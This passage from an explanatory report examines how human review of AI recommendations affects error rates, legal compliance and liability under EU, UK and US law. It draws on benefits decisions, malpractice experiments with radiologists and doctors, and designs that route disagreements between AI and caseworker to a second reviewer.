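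A second verifier changes the kind of error more than the number. Suppose a system produces 10,000 matches, 500 of them wrong, and each verifier, like the careful caseworker, rejects 40% of wrong matches and 1% of right ones. One verifier lets 300 wrong matches through and rejects 95 right ones, for a total of 395 errors. If two verifiers work independently and both must accept a match, they let 180 wrong matches through (500 × 0.6²) and reject about 189 right ones, for a total of about 369 errors.

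That trade-off may still be worthwhile, because detaining the wrong person is usually worse than having to search again for the right one. The benefit shrinks if the second verifier knows that the first has confirmed the match, or if poor images mislead both.

### What the logs must contain

The Act is stricter about the record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, every high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws can change the period. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the office may control few of the logs.

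Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help providers and deployers monitor the system. It doesn't list the fields a benefits tool must record, so a log might comply without showing whether the caseworker saw the recommendation, what he thought beforehand or why he changed his mind. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

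A log with too little detail could also make it harder for a deployer to comply with Article 86 of the Act, which will let people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. If the log doesn't show whether the caseworker opened the recommendation to refuse, the office can't reliably tell the woman what part the AI played.

Six months may also be too short for her. If her appeal takes eight months, the office may have deleted its logs before the panel considers her claim, unless another law required it to keep them.

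Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates as well as store its logs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. However, neither article requires the office to measure how well people correct the AI, so it could meet the storage rule without calculating a catch rate.

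### A human in charge does not make a system low-risk

An office can't avoid these requirements by leaving the final decision to a caseworker, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and human involvement doesn't change that purpose. On this reading, the benefits tool is high-risk under both mandatory review and optional consultation.

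The Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare material for an assessment or improve work that a person has already completed. How people use a system can help to show that it fits one of these categories. Software that puts scanned documents in date order might qualify. Software that labels a deposit as wages and recommends refusal would be much harder to exempt, even if a caseworker had to click "accept".

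Splitting the tool into smaller parts wouldn't help much either, because the Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output materially influenced an individual decision. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, and assessing someone's finances from their bank statements probably counts as profiling.

A provider has to classify its system before selling it. A tool sold for deciding claims therefore doesn't become low-risk when an office runs it in shadow mode, with its output hidden from caseworkers. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. An office that runs a prototype on real claims can't assume that it is outside the Act just because caseworkers never see the recommendations.

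The Commission published the guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that it planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. Adoption would not make them binding because, as the Commission acknowledges, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

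The high-risk duties don't apply yet either, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

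These dates are fixed even if the technical standards are late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so providers have no finished standard for oversight or logging. Systems in use before the duties begin generally fall under them only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply even without such changes, and the Commission gives them until 2 August 2030.

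### When a person's part in a decision counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

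Europe's data-protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, one click by a caseworker could be enough to make a decision no longer "solely" automated, and the right would offer little protection.

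In the woman's case, a caseworker who reads the bank statement before deciding has probably taken a real part in the decision, even if he gets it wrong. A caseworker who reads only the AI's line about income probably has not. Under optional consultation, a caseworker who settles the claim from the documents without opening the AI's recommendation has clearly decided it himself.

These requirements do not depend on whether the person improves the decisions. The sceptical caseworker is involved enough that the decisions are not solely automated under Article 22, although the office would make fewer mistakes without that involvement. A caseworker who accepted every recommendation would add no errors, but the office's decisions would then probably count as solely automated.

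The Court of Justice took a broad view of who makes the decision in the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender often could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. A company that supplies recommendations may therefore come under Article 22 even if an employee of its customer makes the final choice.

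The Court did not give a number for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That finding is persuasive, but it doesn't settle how much the score influenced the lender because, as in Dane County, the lender and the score might often have agreed anyway. Few claimants could obtain a comparison of decisions made with and without the score, so courts will probably have to infer reliance from how the organisation works.

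The Uber litigation in the Netherlands was about the quality of the human check. Drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that a specialist risk team had examined the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account in 2021, but in April 2023 the court of appeal found for drivers on this point because it was not satisfied that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic.

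Organisations that rely on human review should therefore expect to have to prove it. In such a case, a log that contains only "reviewed by" and a name would be weak evidence for the benefits office. It would help more to have a record of the times, the documents opened and the reasons given. The organisation may also have to explain its method to the person affected. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

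### Britain allows more automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU, then replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations that further specify which kinds of involvement qualify.

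The bigger change is that organisations can now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a fully automated decision on a sickness benefit would face more restrictions than one based only on bank statements.

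Human intervention on request, unlike review before the decision takes effect, can help only the people who ask for it. If only 10 of the 200 wrongly refused claimants in the running example asked for a person to look again, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would correct four of those refusals. More would be corrected if the notice were clear and asking were easy, but that would still depend on claimants knowing that something had gone wrong.

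The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, describes a meaningful check in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the 2025 Act but deals with the same problem. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

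The ICO adds that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a low override rate can come from an accurate AI, as the Catalan prison figures showed. An organisation whose reviewers usually agree with the system should therefore be able to produce other evidence of their assessment.

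### Contrasting American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and its rules vary by state and industry. In September 2025, California approved privacy regulations for businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans or healthcare. From January 2027, these businesses must give notice, answer requests for information about a decision and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

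The duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than the single word "solely", but the regulations set no minimum time for the analysis. A business also has a motive to overstate what its reviewers do.

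Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have applied the state's discrimination rules to automated systems that make decisions or help people make them. Employers must keep the related data for four years, compared with six months in the EU. Adding a manager to the process doesn't exempt an employer from these rules. In September 2026, California also adopted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. Rules on decisions made by AI alone still need some way to deal with a manager who signs whatever the system proposes.

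A third Californian approach requires case-by-case review. Since January 2025, a health insurer may not let AI refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. If they did, that procedure would be hard to reconcile with such a rule.

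This law also directs review to refusals, where it is more likely to reduce errors. In the running example, the average caseworker reduces errors when reviewing only refusals but adds errors when reviewing every claim.

Under a 2016 federal statute, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so an AI that marks mammograms remains a device however carefully the radiologist works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued revised guidance on these conditions in January 2026.

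The developer has to explain what the software is for, what information it uses and how it reaches its recommendations. The developer does not have to show that clinicians check the recommendations or can tell wrong ones from right ones. An explanation makes checking possible, but it may also make a busy doctor more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

The American medical rule and the European guidelines create opposite incentives. A US developer of medical software may avoid regulation by making its advice easier to check, which is useful if the explanations are good. An EU provider can't make a high-risk benefits tool low-risk by adding a reviewer, so it has less reason to add one in name only.

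### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by algorithms alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green concludes that the evidence does not show that people can do the job these policies give them, and argues that many of the policies falsely assume they can.

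Green's other, political objection is that a promise of human oversight can make a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject. Officials then discuss how to supervise the algorithm and pay less attention to whether they should use it. On this view, an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it removes pressure to fix or abandon the system.

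The first objection has considerable experimental support. Warnings and training often failed to stop people from following wrong advice, and recording their own judgement first did not reliably help. But people can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. The screeners in Allegheny County and the judge in Dane County made good use of information that the system lacked or had got wrong.

The second objection is harder to test, because we would need to know which systems agencies would have rejected if they could not have promised human review. The promise plausibly helps agencies win acceptance for a system, since officials in America and Britain have answered concerns about the use of AI in benefits decisions by saying that a person decides. That doesn't show that they would have abandoned the AI if they couldn't have made the promise.

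Green proposes that the agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic process approved it. He calls this institutional oversight because it puts the main burden on the agency rather than on the official using the algorithm.

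The benefits office could produce some of that evidence before launch by testing caseworkers on invented claims, with both right and wrong recommendations. If caseworkers corrected 40 of 100 wrong recommendations, the catch rate would again be between about 30% and 50%. If they also wrongly changed 10 of 1,000 right ones, the false-override rate would probably be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the first rate has to be more than 19 times the second. The measured ratio is 40, but it is only about 16 with the least favourable values, so the test would not show whether the ratio is high enough. With 4,000 right recommendations and 40 wrong changes, the upper limit for the false-override rate would fall to about 1.4%, and the lowest ratio would be about 22, even with this cautious way of combining the two ranges. This larger test would take about 410 hours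 at six minutes per claim, which seems reasonable for an office that plans to spend 1,000 hours a month on review. The office would have to repeat the test because the caseworkers might be more alert during it than six months later.

Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the human oversight, but an accurate description can lack any evidence that the oversight catches errors.

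There are still good reasons to keep the mandates. Without a legal right to meaningful human involvement, the Uber drivers would have had no rule to test the company's account of its risk team against. A benefits office that no longer had to involve people might well dismiss the caseworkers and keep the AI, leaving Green's objections to the algorithm unaddressed. The people who approve a system before launch also can't anticipate every unusual case. The woman with the insurance payment needs someone who can read the insurer's letter and has the authority to override the recommendation, even if the system passed every test the year before.

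Human involvement has some value that error rates don't measure. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her circumstances to a person who can act on them. That is a reason to protect her right to a human decision, but it doesn't justify telling her that a caseworker's sign-off protects her from mistakes. The mandates would be easier to defend if legislators kept reviewers' power to override the system and also required agencies to measure and publish how often reviewers catch its errors and how often they wrongly override it. An agency whose reviewers made decisions worse would then have to change the review or explain why it was keeping it.

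## Who is blamed and who is liable when the decision is wrong

Suppose the caseworker accepts the AI's recommendation and the woman with the insurance payment loses her benefit. The AI's provider built a system that mistakes insurance payments for wages, the office (the deployer) gave the caseworker 90 seconds for the claim, and the caseworker (the reviewer) clicked "accept". All three helped cause the mistake, but the woman may blame only the caseworker, whose name is on the letter, and a court might hold only the office liable.

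Legal liability usually requires more than a wrong decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that American and German malpractice law both require a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a link between the breach and the injury. A doctor who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly has not breached the duty. By contrast, a panel hearing a benefits appeal can reverse a refusal without finding that anyone was careless.

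The arrangement an office chooses affects what each side can argue after a wrongful refusal.

| What happened | Argument against the caseworker | Argument against the office or provider |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review: he accepted "refuse" | He had the power to change it | The office gave him too little time, or the provider did not disclose a known weakness |
| Mandatory review: he changed "grant" to "refuse" | He rejected correct advice | Nobody told him how accurate the AI was |
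| Optional consultation: he never opened the AI's correct advice | He ignored help that was one click away | The office left the choice to him |
| Shadow mode: the system stored "grant" out of his sight | He misread the evidence | The office held the right answer and did not look at it |

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

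One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early news reports blamed on human error. The operators did make it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the water level in the tank holding the reactor core. The operators had to judge it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they wrongly concluded that the core had enough water.

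Elish also describes how rules can put the blame on the operator. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The autopilot had met its certification standard, so under the rules only the pilots had failed. A benefits office would create a similar rule if it approved an AI on condition that a caseworker checked every claim. Each wrongful refusal would then count as the caseworker's failure, and the AI would keep its approval.

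In the office that gives its caseworkers 90 seconds for each of 40,000 claims, 2,080 wrong decisions go out under their names. The caseworkers made 380 of those errors themselves and missed 1,700 made by the AI. With six minutes per claim and their usual catch rate of 40%, they would have caught 500 of the 1,700. Disciplining them for all 2,080 would punish them for 500 errors that the office's own staffing caused and another 1,200 that they would have missed even with enough time.

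Some blame still belongs to reviewers. A caseworker who has six minutes to review a case and spends them on email has plenty of control over the result. The case of the Uber safety driver is harder to judge. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the driver was looking down. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which could have stopped the car, did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her job was to watch the road, so it is reasonable to blame her to some extent. But Uber chose to rely on a person staying alert in a car that mostly drove itself, which people are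 known to do badly.

Uber paid a settlement to the victim's family, even though the driver received the criminal conviction. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and doesn't claim that the law always follows them. Her examples are famous accidents, which can show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced them to the manufacturer's software. The patients who objected to Cigna's denials likewise sued Cigna, not the doctors who had signed them.

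People consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins University researchers cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). The researchers attribute this to the belief that whoever operates a technology controls how it is used. Radiologists themselves are divided. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcome and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

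### How people judge a doctor who rejects the AI's advice

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose.

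The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case, whereas American courts generally use juries.

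| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

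All four groups thought it less reasonable to reject advice to give the standard dose than to accept it. They judged accepting and rejecting advice to give a non-standard dose about equally reasonable. The Americans in 2020 rated accepting the non-standard advice 0.54 points higher, but that difference was within the limit Tobia and colleagues had set in advance for treating the ratings as equivalent. So a doctor who rejected the AI's non-standard advice and gave the standard dose was not judged more reasonable than one who followed the advice.

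The first two rows mix two influences, because a doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two. In 2020, each dose, standard or non-standard, scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had advised against it. The standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than the non-standard dose, whether or not the doctor had followed the AI.

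In the 2023 American sample, the AI's backing had an effect of 0.42 points and standard care an effect of 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication. The pattern was the same, but the AI's influence was only about a third as large. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years. The researchers also recruited the two samples through different companies, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

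These ratings are limited evidence of how a jury would decide. Even the Americans who read in 2023 about a doctor rejecting standard advice gave an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. Participants heard no competing expert witnesses, did not discuss the case with other jurors, and all judged a case involving the same cancer patient.

Every patient in the experiment was harmed, so the results cannot show the advantage of preventing an injury by rejecting bad advice. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk is the probability of harm multiplied by the probability of being found liable for it. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's dose has a 30% chance of injuring her patient and her own choice has a 10% chance. If a jury would find her liable for 40% of injuries when she followed the AI and 70% when she rejected its advice, her risk is 12% if she follows the advice and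 7% if she rejects it. Rejecting the advice is legally safer for her, even though a jury would be more likely to find her liable if the patient were injured.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Brown University psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the study's five conditions. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants were also told the AI's error rate.

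In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used. That fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance, and rose to 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Disagreement from the AI therefore hurt the radiologist's defence much more than agreement helped it.

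Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Among those told that the AI had also missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI's "all clear" results are mistaken. Telling participants the AI's error rates also helped radiologists who had contradicted it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and forget that it makes mistakes, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

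Telling jurors an AI's error rate can also correct for hindsight. Suppose an AI checks 10,000 brain scans, of which 100 show a bleed. It flags 90 of those and 810 healthy ones, so 90% of its flags are false alarms. Jurors in a malpractice case know that the flag on the patient's scan was correct, but the radiologist saw it as one of 900 flags, most of which she was right to dismiss. With the error rate, jurors can better judge her by what she knew at the time, though they would still need to find out how carefully she looked at this scan.

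For a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team gave 282 people another version of the brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed and the patient suffered brain damage. One group of 142 participants was told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other 140 were told that she read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. In the first group, 106 people (74.7%) thought she had failed in her duty to the patient, compared with 74 (52.9%) in the second. The difference was 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

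Both radiologists dismissed the same correct AI flag and caused the same injury, so participants were judging how the radiologists had worked. Participants may have given credit for the first reading without AI, or just for looking twice, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

Double reading could therefore protect a hospital legally even if it caught no more bleeds. The evidence that an independent first judgement improves accuracy is weak, as the heart-sound experiment showed. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that double reading will take longer and that each practice has to weigh the time against the legal risk. Radiologists might help patients more by spending that time on the hardest scans.

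### A stored flag becomes evidence

These experiments suggest that a log could change the outcome of a lawsuit. If a hospital deletes the AI's flag, a missed bleed looks like a case without AI, in which about 56% of mock jurors sided with the patient. If the hospital keeps the flag, the figure is closer to 73%. The stored flag would also help the patient's lawyer find out what happened.

According to Parikh and Lexa, some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently on the images in their picture archive, and some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with an AI's false alarm. They object that this adds work of little value, which slows radiologists down and causes resentment.

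In the example with 900 flags, a radiologist who took a minute to explain each of the 810 false alarms would spend 13.5 hours on notes. The archive would also contain 810 marks on healthy people's scans. If one of those people had a bleed a month later, the old mark might look like a warning the radiologist had ignored, even if the scan had been clear at the time.

On balance, the case for keeping the software's flags seems stronger than the case for discarding them, as long as the hospital also tracks how many turn out to be false. An injured patient has a strong interest in knowing that the hospital's own software had found the problem. The hospital needs the stored flags to calculate how often its radiologists dismiss correct ones. A colleague could also recheck dismissed flags the same day, when treatment might still help. The flags can also help the defence, since they are the best source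 for the error rates that made mock jurors more forgiving.

The main worry is defensive agreement, in which professionals go along with the AI to protect themselves. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

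A rough calculation suggests how strong this pressure might be. Suppose a radiologist considers only her own legal risk and regards an unnecessary follow-up scan as 5% as bad as losing a lawsuit. If every missed bleed led to a lawsuit, she would order the scan whenever the probability of a bleed, multiplied by her chance of losing, was above 5%. With the mock jurors' figures, her threshold would be an 8.9% chance of a bleed with no AI and 6.9% with a stored flag, a modest change. But if only half of injured patients sued when there was no flag and all sued when there was one, her threshold would fall from about 18% to 7%.

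This describes an incentive, and neither of Bernstein's experiments observed radiologists at work. Even a radiologist with no fear of blame should be more willing to order a follow-up scan after an AI flag, because the flag is evidence of a bleed. A rise in follow-up scans therefore would not prove that radiologists were practicing defensive medicine.

Similarly, a benefits office manager who searches the log for cases where the AI was right and the careful caseworker was wrong will find only 95 of the caseworker's 395 errors. The caseworker can avoid those 95 errors by never overriding the AI, but the office's errors would then rise to 500.

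### Liability for not asking

Optional consultation raises the question of whether a professional can be liable for not consulting the AI. The dosage experiments did not test this, because the doctor always received the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues warn against using their results to argue that hospitals should avoid buying such systems, because they did not study doctors who had no such system.

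The pressure to follow AI is expected to grow as its use becomes common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what others do. By this reasoning, a British doctor who didn't use the AI stethoscope from the TRICORDER trial would have a good defence, since many of the practices that received one had stopped using it within a year.

Common practice is not always a defence, however. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court might apply the same reasoning to doctors who did not use an AI that was cheap, accurate and already on their screens.

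NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 of seeking laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. Such laws would give doctors less reason to agree with the AI just to protect themselves from liability. If drafted too broadly, they could also protect a doctor who dismissed an AI tool's flag without opening the scan, and leave the patient with nobody to sue.

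In shadow mode, the system never displays its recommendation, so the person cannot have ignored it. But a log that stores the recommendation without recording whether anyone saw it could still make the person look careless. The office is harder to defend, because the shadow-mode log in the running example contains 1,425 claims that the AI got right and the caseworkers got wrong. A lawyer might ask why the office collected the AI's answers and didn't read them.

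### Cases in court

Experts cited by Bettelheim say there are few established precedents on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology. According to Penn State's account of the double-reading study, most malpractice claims are settled outside the public record, and the rest can take years to litigate.

This litigation is at an early stage, and two American disputes from 2026 were still over documents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Medical AI Reaches Court* reports that a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth in March to hand over some documents about the nH Predict algorithm. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used it to stop paying for patients who still needed care. In September, a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent, which sells a navigation system for sinus surgery, in a dispute over redacted documents. Two patients claim in lawsuits that the system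 was involved in surgical injuries to an artery that led to strokes. Acclarent denies the claims, and its parent company says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries.

Neither ruling decided who was liable, but both show that litigants can obtain records about how a company tested, described and supervised its system. If a provider's own tests had shown that its model mistook insurance payments for wages, that record would weaken any attempt to blame only the caseworker. Without such records, it can be hard to prove what caused an error. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of legal and ethical research, says that traditional doctrine places liability on clinicians and that the cause of an error is difficult to establish because AI is opaque.

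A government can also end up paying compensation. In September 2025, Australia agreed to pay a further A$475 million to people harmed by Robodebt, a scheme that had wrongly accused benefit recipients of owing money. Robodebt used crude averages of annual income, not AI, and had removed much of the checking that officials used to do. With fewer officials involved in each decision, the errors were harder to present as mistakes by individuals.

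American lawmakers and doctors are trying to move some responsibility away from the individual reviewer. New Californian laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as AI developers, answerable for how AI behaves in clinical care, according to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026). The American Medical Association also published non-binding guidance in October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. Under this guidance, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

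By that standard, the caseworker with 90 seconds would bear only a small share of the responsibility for the refusal of the woman's claim. He had the authority to grant it but little time to find out why he should. The office set the time limit and could have audited the AI's refusals, and the provider was best placed to know which kinds of payment its model misread.

Contracts can undo such a division. An indemnification clause obliges one party to cover another's losses, so a hospital that signs one may have to pay for harm that the vendor's software caused. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's liability framework, which divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, targets these clauses. A benefits office that buys an AI should check for one before it signs, because it could otherwise have to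 pay for a mistake even after showing that the vendor caused it.

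## Choosing and combining the three arrangements

An office choosing between the arrangements needs to know how many errors each leaves and how much staff time each takes. The table shows the results for the running example. It assumes that a full look at a claim takes six minutes and that, under optional consultation, each recommendation the caseworker opens adds one minute.

| Arrangement | Errors on 10,000 claims | Hours of human work |
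|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 500 | 0 |
| Mandatory review by the careful caseworker | 395 | 1,000 |
| Mandatory review by the average caseworker | 585 | 1,000 |
| Optional consultation, mostly on well-chosen claims | 700 | 1,033 |
| Optional consultation on random claims | 1,300 | 1,033 |
| Automatic logging alone | 1,500 | 1,000 |

The three arrangements take almost the same amount of work, because a caseworker looks at every claim in all of them. They differ much more in the number of errors, and only review by the careful caseworker leads to fewer errors than using the AI alone.

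This ranking depends on the assumption that the AI is right 95% of the time and the caseworker 85%. If the accuracies were reversed, the AI alone would make 1,500 errors and logging alone would leave 500. If the careful caseworker still caught 40% of wrong recommendations and changed 1% of right ones, his review would leave 985 errors. The office would therefore make fewer errors by logging the AI's recommendations without showing them to him.

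Logging alone comes last in the table because nobody reads the log until the letters have gone out. If someone reads it earlier, the office can catch many of the errors in time.

### Examining disagreements

Suppose the caseworker decides every claim without seeing the AI's recommendation, and the system logs both answers. If they match, the decision takes effect. If they differ, a second caseworker examines the claim and makes the final decision.

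When the AI's errors are independent of the first caseworker's, the two disagree on 1,850 claims. If the second caseworker decides 90% of these correctly, 185 are decided wrongly. The AI and the first caseworker make the same mistake on another 75, for a total of 260 wrong decisions. The design takes 1,185 hours, which is 185 more than logging alone, and results in 1,240 fewer errors.

The shared errors limit what this design can do, because they look like agreement and never reach the second caseworker. With *P* errors by the first caseworker, *A* by the AI, *S* shared between them and a share *r* of disagreements resolved rightly,

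errors = *S* + (1 − *r*) × (*P* + *A* − 2*S*)

| Share of the AI's 500 errors that the caseworker also makes | Shared errors | Disagreements | Errors left if 90% are resolved rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75 | 1,850 | 260 |
| 50% | 250 | 1,500 | 400 |
| 75% | 375 | 1,250 | 500 |
| 100% | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |

If the first caseworker makes three-quarters of the same errors as the AI, the design is no better than the AI alone. Even a second caseworker who never made a mistake would leave every shared error uncorrected. To reduce shared errors, the office has to make the two answers more independent, for example by letting the first caseworker phone the claimant instead of relying on the same blurred scan as the AI.

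Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested this design on six existing sets of human and AI judgements about skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical events and whether defendants would be arrested again. In all six, the design was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was always less accurate than the AI alone, even for rearrests, where the AI was only slightly better than people.

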